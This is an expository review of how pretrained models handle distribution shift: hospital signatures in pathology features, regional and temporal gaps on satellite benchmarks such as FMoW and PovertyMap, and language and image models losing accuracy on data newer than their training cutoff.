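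All 20 pathology models recognized tumours better than DINOv2-B did, so pretraining on slides clearly helps with the main task. But it doesn't reliably suppress information about the hospital in a model's features. DINOv2-B had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, and the hospital was slightly harder to identify from its features than from those of any pathology model. A likely reason is that DINOv2-B was trained on ordinary photographs, which don't show the differences between laboratories that appear throughout the pathology models' training slides.

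Pretraining on similar slides may matter too. Midnight-12k, pretrained only on TCGA, ranked first for median margin on a TCGA test and seventh on Camelyon. Grisi and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the overlap with TCGA, but the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because other models pretrained on TCGA had no such advantage and Midnight-12k also ranked first on a third dataset.

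### Whether the classifier can ignore the hospital

Features that encode which hospital a slide came from may do no harm, because features always contain information that a given task doesn't need, and a classifier trained on them can give the hospital no weight. Similarly, on Waterbirds, a new last layer trained on balanced data learned to ignore the background.

De Jong and colleagues doubt that it works as well here. They found that when a linear classifier misclassified a patch, a nearest-neighbour classifier had often misclassified it too, because of neighbours from the same centre. This is suggestive at best, since both methods would fail on a patch with few clues about its organ.

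Their other argument is geometric. If a tumour shifts a patch's features by a vector u, and a change of hospital shifts them by a vector v at an angle θ to u, then a linear classifier that ignores the hospital must have a weight vector perpendicular to v. This leaves it a tumour signal of |u| sin θ, which is the full signal at 90 degrees and half of it at 30 degrees. De Jong and colleagues expect the two directions to overlap because hospitals treat different patients, so the marks a hospital leaves on its slides correlate with real medical differences.

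Grisi and colleagues tested this more directly, using a procedure from PathoROB. They trained linear classifiers on fixed features and varied how strongly hospital and diagnosis were correlated in the training data, from none to perfect. As the correlation rose, models with larger median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of two other datasets. The rank correlation was weaker for hospitals outside the training data, at 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77, presumably because images from a new hospital are also unfamiliar.

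In the same test with prostate biopsies from two centres, the size of the loss varied among four models that process whole slides. Over the range of correlations, MOOZY and PRISM lost 6.5% and 7.8% of their above-chance performance at the familiar centres, while TITAN and Prov-GigaPath lost 18.9% and 24.5%.

The optimistic view is roughly right if the classifier's training data are balanced across hospitals. If one hospital supplies most of the tumours, some models' features are much safer to use than others'. Balanced data can be hard to get for a rare cancer treated at a few specialist centres.

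*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Three foundation models, including TITAN, showed "encouraging robustness", particularly when the training data included a small number of slides with varied stains. A few well-chosen examples also helped a lot in the work on spurious correlations.

### New slides from the same hospital

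Some of the apparent hospital effect may come from individual slides. PANDA-PLUS-Bench contains 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, all from one Dutch hospital, Radboud. The task is to grade the tissue as benign or as one of three Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the glands look. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

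Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven pathology models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers using the models' features were right 72% to 80% of the time when they learned from some patches of a slide and classified the rest. Accuracy fell to between 47% and 60% when they learned from eight slides and classified patches from the ninth. A classifier given only the features could tell which of the nine slides a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

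Most of the models barely beat a classifier that always predicted "pattern 4", which would average about 46% across the nine slides by the paper's patch counts. But the drop in scores from familiar to new slides overstates the effect of slide-specific marks, because each slide also has its own mix of patterns. A classifier that always predicted the most common pattern on each slide would average about 55%, so the changing mix could explain around nine points of a gap that ranges from 20 to 27 points.

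The best model, HistoEncoder, was the only one its developers had trained specifically on prostate tissue. It also received larger patches than the others, which may account for part of its lead. With only nine slides, the ranking of the models is uncertain.

Converting the images to greyscale lowered accuracy on new slides by only 0.5 to 4 points, and classifiers could still tell which slide an image came from, so colour is only part of what distinguishes the slides. Ebbert and Della Corte point to texture and compression artefacts, though some of the difference must also be real variation in patients' tissue.

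### Removing the mark after pretraining

The established remedy is stain normalization, which recolours each image to match a reference. Batch correction instead adjusts the features statistically so that data from different hospitals look alike. BIFOLD reports that such methods substantially reduced hospital-driven errors in the PathoROB study but did not eliminate them. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, performance still dropped across medical centres when Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalization with batch correction.

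More recent work changes the pretrained network itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, which uses a public dataset of 46 kinds of human tissue. The dataset's makers stained the tissue using 13 protocols and scanned it on seven scanners, giving 91 versions of each of 16,278 locations. At each training step, SPECTRA compares 900 locations under two of these conditions. It makes each location's features more similar to those of the same location in the other condition, and less similar to those of the 899 others. SPECTRA adjusts fewer than 5% as many parameters as the original network has, and the selected versions trained for at most 200 steps.

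Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv reported gains from their own method. The table gives the average PathoROB index for five models that both groups fine-tuned.

| Model | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
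| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

A short round of fine-tuning on matched images greatly improved Phikon-v2, even on slides from hospitals that supplied none of the fine-tuning data. In the clustering test on Camelyon, which covers five such hospitals, the agreement between the model's clusters and the hospitals fell from 0.46 to 0.01, while the agreement with metastasis rose from 0.00 to 0.67. This brought Phikon-v2 nearly to the level of Virchow2, whose pretraining data included 3.1 million slides.

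Both results need some caution. As of September 2026, the preprint by Filiot and colleagues had no method section, so nobody else could reproduce the procedure. SPECTRA's code is public, but its developers used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each network to keep, which inflates its score on that index. Gains were smaller in the independent tests, where the average area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) rose by 0.009 to 0.038 across 38 slide-classification tasks.

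SPECTRA also made some results worse. On one TCGA classification dataset, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores, or they may have lost useful information about the tissue. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Testing diagnostic accuracy on slides from new hospitals would help settle this, but neither group did so.

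## Satellite images from other regions and later years

Satellite images, like tissue slides, come from specialized instruments, and labelled examples are scarce in many of the places where the software would be most useful. Models pretrained on web images classify satellite images much more accurately than earlier models, but they have done less to reduce the differences in accuracy between regions. On FMoW, the standard benchmark for this problem, the best published result for the worst region is still about 11 points below the average.

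### How overhead images differ from web photographs

Satellites view the ground from above, so a school appears as a roof and a yard rather than the front shown in most photographs. Scale also varies much more than in web photographs. One pixel covers about 30 metres of ground in Landsat images, 10 metres in Sentinel-2 images and 0.6 metres in some commercial images. A typical house is smaller than a Landsat pixel. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) also lists object texture and sensor noise among the differences from web images.

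Many satellites also record light that people can't see. Sentinel-2 records thirteen ranges of wavelengths, called spectral bands, while CLIP's image network takes only red, green and blue. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) tested CLIP on satellite images using three of their eight channels.

The other obstacle is that CLIP's training depends on captions, and satellite archives mostly hold coordinates and dates without descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports low zero-shot results for CLIP on FMoW and substantial improvement from fine-tuning. WiSE-FT, one of the methods compared, takes a weighted average of the parameters of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Its best setting on FMoW gave 90% of the weight to the fine-tuned model, which suggests that the zero-shot model contributed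 little.

### Two shifts in one benchmark

FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a collection of more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, turned part of it into a test of distribution shift, FMoW-WILDS. A model must classify each colour image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a crop field, a solar farm or a swimming pool. It trains on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. The main test set has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018, and a second has 11,327 images from the training years. Both test sets show places absent from the training data.

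The benchmark combines shifts in time and region. The main test set contains only images from years absent from training. All five world regions appear in training, but unevenly, with the fewest images from Africa and Oceania. As a baseline, Koh and colleagues pretrained a DenseNet-121, a conventional image network, on ImageNet and fine-tuned it in the standard way.

| Region | Training years | 2016–2018 | Change in points |
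|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |

Africa was one of the two best regions in the training years, so a shortage of African training images can't by itself explain the large drop. Time alone can't explain it either, since Europe and Asia lost only about three points. The large gap appeared only when the two shifts occurred together.

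Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift may partly explain the model's later decline in Africa, where images include far more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. But that difference presumably existed in the training years too, when the model did well in Africa, so the mix of classes there would need to have changed over time. They found no comparably large change in the mix of classes between the earlier and later images overall, though a change within Africa could easily be missed in that comparison. They also considered a new satellite sensor that came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping then. Finally, they suggest that Africa's buildings and land use differ more from those of other regions and changed more over the period.

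Koh and colleagues measured how much of the drop comes from the shift rather than from harder images by replacing half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total the same. On the same later test images, average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.4%, and accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. Changing the training method instead of the data brought no improvement over standard training, whether with Group DRO, which trains for the worst group, or with two methods that push a network towards features common to all years.

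### What fine-tuned CLIP changed

In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) fine-tuned a large CLIP image network on the original training images from 2002 to 2013. The table compares their results with those of Koh and colleagues on the test images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Average | Worst region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet pretraining | 53.0% | 32.3% | 20.7 |
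| The same, with half the training images newer | 57.4% | 48.6% | 8.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, standard fine-tuning | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, location added | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 |

CLIP improved average and worst-region accuracy by about 15 points each, so the gap between them hardly changed. Worst-region accuracy did rise from 61% to 71% of average accuracy. But the much smaller DenseNet with some newer labelled images was slightly more accurate in the worst region than CLIP was without them.

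It is harder to tell whether CLIP reduced the accuracy lost over time. Its average accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 is higher than the DenseNet's on images from the training years, but Crasto and Rolf's main comparison gives no CLIP result for the training years. On FMoW, models' accuracy under the shift closely tracks their accuracy without it, so much of CLIP's gain in later years probably came with a similar gain in the training years. If so, pretraining on web data made the model better at recognizing land use in general, without making either shift much less harmful. The CLIP model also has 428 million parameters, so some of the gain may come from its size rather than its pretraining data.

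The last row of the table uses information that satellite images carry anyway, their coordinates. Crasto and Rolf give the model a separate final layer for each region and combine the layers' answers according to where the image was taken:

prediction = Σ_j β_j(ℓ) h_j(g(x)).

Here g(x) is the image's features, h_j is the final layer for region j, ℓ is a numerical description of the location, and β_j(ℓ) is the weight given to layer j at that location. The prediction for an image from Morocco could use the European layer as well as the African one. During training, the part of the network that processes coordinates also predicts the region, which encourages it to learn regional differences. This part builds on GeoCLIP, a model pretrained on photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr and their locations, so web data contribute here as well.

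When Crasto and Rolf used only the region's name instead of coordinates, worst-region accuracy fell from 55.8% to 51.7%. The best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard in November 2025 was 51.8%. The 55.8% may be slightly inflated because it is the best result from eight variants, and the other seven scored between 49.1% and 53.1%.

### Estimating wealth in countries without surveys

Unlike land use, wealth can't be checked by looking at an image. Most African countries go at least four years between national surveys of household consumption or assets, according to Koh and colleagues, so a model that estimates wealth from satellite images could help direct aid. Their PovertyMap benchmark tests whether such a model works in a country that isn't in its training data.

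PovertyMap covers 19,669 villages and urban areas in 23 African countries. Each image has seven Landsat channels and an eighth for nighttime light, and the model predicts an index of household assets based on survey answers. In each of five rounds, the model trains on 13 or 14 countries and is tested on four or five others. Koh and colleagues measure the correlation r between predicted and actual wealth, overall and for rural and urban places separately.

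A small network trained from scratch reached a correlation of 0.82 in countries it had trained on and 0.78 in new ones. These figures understate the loss, because a model can get a high overall correlation largely by telling towns, which are richer on average, from villages. Among rural places alone, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.46, so the share of the variation in wealth that the predictions account for (the square of the correlation) fell from about 32% to 21%. When Koh and colleagues trained on the same number of images drawn from all the countries, the rural correlation in the test countries was 0.60, so most of the loss came from testing in new countries.

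Part of the problem may be concept shift. In Kenya and Uganda, researchers have used thatched roofs as a sign of poverty and metal roofs as a sign of wealth, but Koh and colleagues warn that metal roofs might be a sign of poverty elsewhere. The correct label for the same image would then differ between countries, and a model could not learn this from any number of unlabelled images.

Some of the error comes from the survey's location data, not the model. To protect privacy, the survey organizers move the recorded position of rural places by up to 10 kilometres. The images are about 6.7 kilometres wide, so some may not show the village. This limits accuracy both in countries the model was trained on and in new ones, so it doesn't explain the drop in accuracy from one to the other.

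Crasto and Rolf added location coordinates and raised the lower of the urban and rural correlations in new countries from 0.45 to 0.57, the same as the early baseline achieved in countries it had trained on. They still used a small image network trained from scratch, so the improvement shows the value of coordinates but provides little evidence about pretraining on web images.

### Whether to pretrain on satellite images

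Siméoni and colleagues tested whether pretraining works better on satellite images than on web photographs, which look very different. They trained two versions of the largest DINOv3 model with the same method, one on about 1.7 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images with a resolution of 0.6 metres. After pretraining, they kept both networks fixed and trained only the parts that turn features into answers. In the table, higher is better in the first four rows and lower is better in the last three.

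| Test | Web-trained | Satellite-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GEO-Bench, average of six classification tasks | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| GEO-Bench, average of six tasks that label each pixel | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| iSAID, outlining objects | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| DIOR, locating objects | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Error in tree height, familiar data | 2.4 m | 2.2 m |
| Error in tree height, France | 2.17 m | 2.02 m |
| Error in tree height, São Paulo | 5.9 m | 5.5 m |

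The web-trained model was slightly better than the satellite-trained one at recognizing land cover and clearly better at outlining and locating objects. Using three colour channels, it also had a higher GEO-Bench average than specialized models that used more bands. An unfamiliar viewpoint is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems, provided labelled satellite images are available for the final step. The satellite-trained model was better at estimating tree height, which Siméoni and colleagues attribute to what it had learned about the sensor's physical properties. It was also better at identifying the cause of deforestation (62.3 compared with 57.9), one of the six classification tasks.

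Only the tree-height tests here use models trained on one collection and tested on others. For São Paulo, both models had more than twice the error they had on familiar data, though the trees there may be harder to measure. An older and much smaller satellite-trained model had an error of 5.4 metres, so a larger network and more data didn't help on this measure.

Lahrichi, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Is Self-Supervised Pre-training on Satellite Imagery Better than ImageNet?*, ran a smaller but more controlled comparison. They collected a million Sentinel-2 images from around the world, about as many as ImageNet contains, and pretrained the same networks on each dataset. They used two methods that need no labels. MAE hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in, while SwAV trains it to assign different views of an image to the same cluster. They then tested the networks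 on six satellite tasks with 64, 256 or 1,024 labelled examples.

Neither satellite nor ImageNet pretraining was consistently better. On LandCoverNet, which maps land cover in Africa, networks that learned by filling in patches scored 0.40 after satellite pretraining and 0.42 after ImageNet pretraining, when only the last part was retrained on 1,024 examples. With the clustering method, satellite pretraining scored higher (0.41 against 0.39). The largest gain from satellite pretraining, from 0.49 to 0.59, was on a global land-cover task. A second set of satellite images gave nearly the same results as the first, so the choice of images probably doesn't explain the mixed results.

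The reconstruction errors are more surprising, because the network pretrained on satellite images filled in missing patches of other satellite images better than the ImageNet network on only three of the six tasks. On the African images its error was 0.098, compared with 0.076 for the ImageNet network, so a global collection may still represent African landscapes poorly. The comparison slightly favours ImageNet, whose larger photographs supplied about four times as many distinct pixels. It also covers only the three visible colours, so satellite pretraining may still help with tasks that depend on other bands.

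### Which parts of the world to pretrain on

In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining on more images from a region improves a model there. They pretrained one type of network seven times, on 700,000 Sentinel-2 images each time. Six sets each came from a different continent, and the seventh had equal shares from all six. They then retrained the last layer on fewer than 5,000 labelled images from a version of FMoW with equal numbers from each continent.

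Accuracy was 33% after pretraining on Europe alone, 23% with the global mixture, 15% with Africa alone and 12% with no pretraining. Full fine-tuning raised these figures to 66%, 54%, 30% and 22%, and widened the gaps between them. Even with fine-tuning on 700,000 labelled images, the best and worst pretraining sets remained more than ten points apart. Pretraining on African images did no better than pretraining on European images when tested on African images.

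Kaur and colleagues looked for what made the European images so useful. Variety across continents, climates or types of land cover correlated only weakly with accuracy. The best predictor was the spectral entropy of individual images,

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of pixels whose value in one band falls into the kth of 100 equal ranges, averaged over bands and images. A picture of open desert, with pixels of similar brightness, has a low H, and a patchwork of fields, roads and houses has a high one. The average was 1.61 for the African set and 2.46 for the European set, and across ten pretraining sets H had a correlation of 0.84 with accuracy.

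With only ten datasets and one type of network, that correlation is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause. It does fit the way the network learns, since filling in a missing piece of bare sand teaches it little. A better African set might therefore include more towns and farms, not just more images. An earlier study by some of the same researchers (Purohit and colleagues, 2025) found that balanced mixtures often beat sets from one region, so Europe's advantage may also depend on how researchers sample the images.

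The study can't show whether models perform worse in Africa. All the pretrained networks scored highest on the African test images and lowest on the European ones, but Kaur and colleagues used the 20 most common classes on each continent, so the tests differ in difficulty. A fairer comparison would be to train one model on a region's own data, a second on data from everywhere else and a third on both, then test all three on the same images from that region. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) makes this comparison for Africa, South Asia and South America, which it describes as under-represented in standard benchmarks.

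### Language models and regional gaps

Few studies have tested multimodal language models on satellite images from different regions. *GeoBS* (2025) compared ChatGPT and two foundation models for satellite images, CROMA and SatMAE, with models built for single tasks. It scored their geographic bias, meaning how unevenly a model performs from place to place. The foundation models had considerably less bias. When fine-tuned, CROMA was almost always more accurate than SatMAE but had much stronger geographic bias. The scores use a radius of 0.01 radians, about 64 kilometres, so they probably capture differences between neighbouring areas better than a gap between Africa and Europe.

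Regional gaps are larger when language models work with locations rather than images. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tested them on reconstructing missing parts of recorded journeys. They did consistently worse in Africa, the Middle East, Oceania, South America and South Asia than in Europe, North America and Southeast Asia, except that GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia. For Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, the difference between Africa and North America reached 50%. Models did no worse on journeys recorded after their training data ended than on earlier ones.

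## Text and images newer than the training data

Satellite models did worse on images from later years, and the same can happen to any model that people keep using after its training ends. For most of the shifts described so far, someone could have collected the missing data, such as photographs of charcoal stoves or slides from one more hospital. But nobody could have collected text about COVID-19 in 2018. Every training set, however large, ends on some date, called the model's training cutoff.

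Models lose more accuracy on newer data when the subject changes quickly. CLIP loses about 1% on ordinary object categories within two years, while a network that classifies yearbook portraits can lose 18 points over a few decades.

### New words, changed facts and changed tasks

New words and topics, such as "Brexiteers" and "COVID-19", are a covariate shift. The model simply has no experience of them.

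Facts can also change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, defines a fact φ as drifted for a model θ if

a*(φ, τ_θ) ≠ a*(φ, t_now),

where a*(φ, t) is the correct answer at time t and τ_θ is the latest date in the model's training data. The question of which team Messi plays for drifted in this sense when he changed clubs. Putting a date in the question removes the conflict, because the answer to "Which team did Messi play for in May 2022?" never changes.

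In other cases, people change how they do a task. One example is sorting arXiv papers into subject categories by title. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that "neural network attack" was originally a popular keyword among security researchers but gradually became more common in machine learning. The most likely category for a title with those words therefore changed, which is a concept shift. Changes to medical guidelines and software libraries combine both effects, since a new guideline is a fact that anyone can look up and also changes the right answer to an old question.

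### Measurements from 2021 to 2023

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of 287-million-parameter language models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from 2018 and 2019, the same years as the test text. They compared the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 21 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely words.

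| Test text from 2018–2019 | Training text includes 2018–2019 | Training text ends in 2017 | Increase | Share of the first model's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The gap widened with each month after the cutoff. It was also largest where the comparison model had the most recent text, so the 16% depends partly on how up to date that model was.

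The difficulty of predicting names and numbers rose fastest, and it rose faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were frequent in the WMT test text but absent or much rarer in the training text. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, almost five times its overall perplexity.

A larger model, with 448 million parameters, had a perplexity about 5.5% lower but got worse on newer text at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text was better. Having 60% more parameters is a small increase by current standards, so this experiment alone isn't enough to settle whether scale helps. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, cites later tests on the FreshBench benchmark in which newer models were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about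 the future.

*Wild-Time* extended the measurements to images and medical records. Yao and colleagues trained models in the standard way on earlier data and tested them on held-out data from the same period and on later data.

| Task | Same period | Later period | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in US yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Death in hospital (area under the ROC curve) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
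| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| arXiv category, from the title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |

The paper reports an average drop of 20%, but the average drop in these results is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. Yao and colleagues tested 13 methods and found none consistently more robust than standard training. For example, training on one period after another raised accuracy on later arXiv titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

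*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) added dates to 12.7 billion image–text pairs from the web and built tests for each year from 2014 to 2022. It compared OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data end in 2020, with open models trained on data up to 2022. On pairs from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's model was about 8% less accurate at matching images with their texts, and the gap was wider when the captions mentioned COVID-19. The gap was only about 1% for sorting images into ImageNet categories, though it reached 4% for motor vehicles. The two groups of models were similarly robust on photographs from Flickr.

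The problem did not show up on the usual ImageNet variants, where OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust. Relying on such tests can also lead developers to choose the wrong data. Garg and colleagues compared training on lightly filtered data with training on pairs that an existing CLIP model had selected for quality. The selected pairs gave results about 6% better on standard tests but more than 5% worse on the dated matching task. Preliminary evidence suggests that the filter favours older pairs, much as the English-only filter favours images from rich countries.

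### How web text changes from year to year

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined three public collections of the kind of web text that developers now use for pretraining. All three were built from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. FineWeb-Edu covers 2013 to 2025, DCLM-Baseline 2013 to 2022 and Nemotron-CC 2013 to 2024.

In all three collections, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix almost every year. To track meaning, Thomas and colleagues used a neural network to turn each document into a list of numbers and followed the yearly average. Within a single collection, the average moved about the distance between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013, and half the distance between FineWeb and DCLM.

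Some of this change comes from what Common Crawl collected rather than from changes in the world. When it widened its coverage in 2017, the number of websites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two collections, and the mix of subjects changed more than in any other year. In the two collections that extend past the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a detector's estimate of how much text was AI-generated was flat before the release and rose sharply afterwards. The other trends began years earlier, so AI-generated text can't be their only cause.

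To measure the effect on models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection, always on 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then tested every model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of the test year's difficulty. The excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly with the gap between them.

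Thomas and colleagues also compared the two directions for each pair of years, training on the earlier year and testing on the later one, or the reverse. Performance fell more when the test data was newer, although they show the size of the difference only in graphs. A likely reason is that text from 2020 still discusses the elections, films and scientific results of 2015, whereas text from 2015 can't discuss those of 2020.

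Tests on a random split don't reveal this drop in performance, even though deployed models are always used on data newer than their training data. But the experiment probably exaggerates the loss from any one time gap, since developers train on many years of data at once.

Thomas and colleagues also tested finished models on dated benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, two OpenAI models from 2026, were less accurate on newer scientific papers when identifying which paper a passage cited. On questions about news articles, however, their accuracy was higher for newer articles, up to 2020.

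In both cases, a recent score predicted the next year's score better than an old one did. To test this more broadly, Thomas and colleagues ran 13 open models on 12 datasets and tested six of the models again with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The table gives the average error in predicting a model's next score, in percentage points. The last column uses 28 models from the public results of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.

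| Prediction based on | Next year, 12 datasets | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

On the 12 datasets, predicting with the most recent score instead of the average of past scores gives an improvement of only about one point, but that can change which model a developer picks. On arXiv titles, the average favoured Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, although a Qwen model was better in ten of them. The improvement on programming problems is much larger. Older problems may have leaked into the models' training data, but using the most recent score still cut the error by 49% in predictions limited to months after each model's cutoff.

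### Whether pretrained features drift less

Even if web text changes steadily, features learned from broad data might change less than features learned for one task. Holzinger and Colletti tested this in *Drift Happens* (2026) on yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. They trained 12 small networks from scratch and retrained only the last layer of nine pretrained ones, including CLIP and DINOv3. For each year, they trained on all portraits up to that year and tested on the later ones.

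The pretrained networks lost 7.9 to 10.4 points of accuracy on later years, compared with almost 14 for the best convolutional networks trained from scratch. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that frozen pretrained encoders trade some accuracy for steadier behaviour over time. However, the pretrained networks were much less accurate to begin with. Guessing scores 50% on this two-class task, so the last column below gives the share of its accuracy above 50% that each model lost.

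| Network | Up to the cutoff year | Later years | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (CNN-L), from scratch | 92.7% | 79.0% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, pretrained | 79.8% | 70.6% | 31% |
| CLIP, pretrained | 73.2% | 64.1% | 39% |
| DINOv3-S, pretrained | 65.8% | 57.9% | 50% |

By this measure pretraining gave no protection, and every pretrained network was less accurate on later portraits than CNN-L. The averages include the earliest cutoffs, at which all the models did little better than guessing. With training data up to 1944, the pretrained networks lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional ones lost 16.7. The portraits were only 32 pixels wide, which may have put the pretrained networks at a disadvantage.

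Holzinger and Colletti mainly argue that the features that most raise accuracy within the training period lose their value first. As evidence, they note that the most accurate networks lost the most points. They also mapped the pixels that most affected the answer. In the large convolutional network, these were scattered over the cheeks and mouth after training on portraits up to 1950, and concentrated at the eyes after training on portraits up to 1970.

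The same pattern appeared when models predicted star ratings from the text of 300,000 Amazon reviews. BiGRU-S, a small network that processes words in order, had the lowest squared error within the training period, 0.68, but its error rose by 0.12 on later reviews. Errors for networks that ignore word order started at about 0.76 and rose by 0.08 to 0.09. BiGRU-S was still more accurate on later reviews, with an error of 0.80 compared with 0.83 for the best network that ignores word order.

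This account is plausible but unproven. More accurate models have more accuracy to lose, larger versions of the yearbook networks often lost more than smaller ones, and the study did not isolate the features responsible.

The study also provides little evidence about what happens after a foundation model's own cutoff. Nearly all the models lost only about three points on arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025, which Holzinger and Colletti attribute to the underlying pretrained network having already learned the vocabulary. That network, RoBERTa, dates from 2019, so most of the "future" papers were written before it existed. Similarly, the yearbook portraits end in 2013, before most of the pretrained image networks existed, so only the final classifier was out of date.

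### Thin data before the cutoff

Models can do worse on newer material even when it predates their training cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models write correct code for particular versions of software libraries. Among models whose cutoffs lie between the releases it covers, scores on the parts of libraries that change fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. Scores on the stable parts stayed flat.

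GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every release in the benchmark, but they too did worse on the changing parts, and the gap grew towards the newest releases. The benchmark's developers attribute this to less code using the newer versions having accumulated by the time of training. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) similarly found that accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. This is probably because older guidelines have had more time to attract citations.

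A model's training cutoff can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, because it takes in knowledge differently at each stage of training. Developers' published cutoff dates can differ from measured ones by months or years.

### Continued training

The most direct remedy is to keep training. Lazaridou and colleagues gave their older model a few training steps on each batch of new documents as it arrived. On the WMT news, overall perplexity fell by only about 1%, from 22.45 to 22.17, but on the new words it fell by 40%, from about 110 to 66. On arXiv abstracts, the updated model reached a perplexity of 20.98, better than the model whose original training data covered the test years. Continued training therefore works well for new words and topics, but it made the model worse on older text, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

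Mixing old data with the new largely prevents this. Garg and colleagues trained CLIP-type models year by year and measured how often they correctly matched an image with its text. The figures are from their second-largest dataset.

| Training each year | Test pairs from earlier years | Same year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data only | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Continue on old and new data | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
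| Start again on all data | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Continuing to train on old and new data took about a quarter of the computation of retraining from scratch each year and performed nearly as well on every measure. But none of the methods improved results on later years by more than a point. Regular updates move the cutoff forward but don't prepare the model for data from after it. The scores in the last column are also low partly because the earliest models, which had the least training, are tested on the most later years.

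Changed facts are harder, because the old statements remain in the data and usually outnumber the new ones. A 2022 study by Luu and colleagues, cited in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), found that continued pretraining recovered only part of the lost performance on eight tasks. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, eight major models did much worse on medical questions that needed an up-to-date verdict, and often gave the outdated one.

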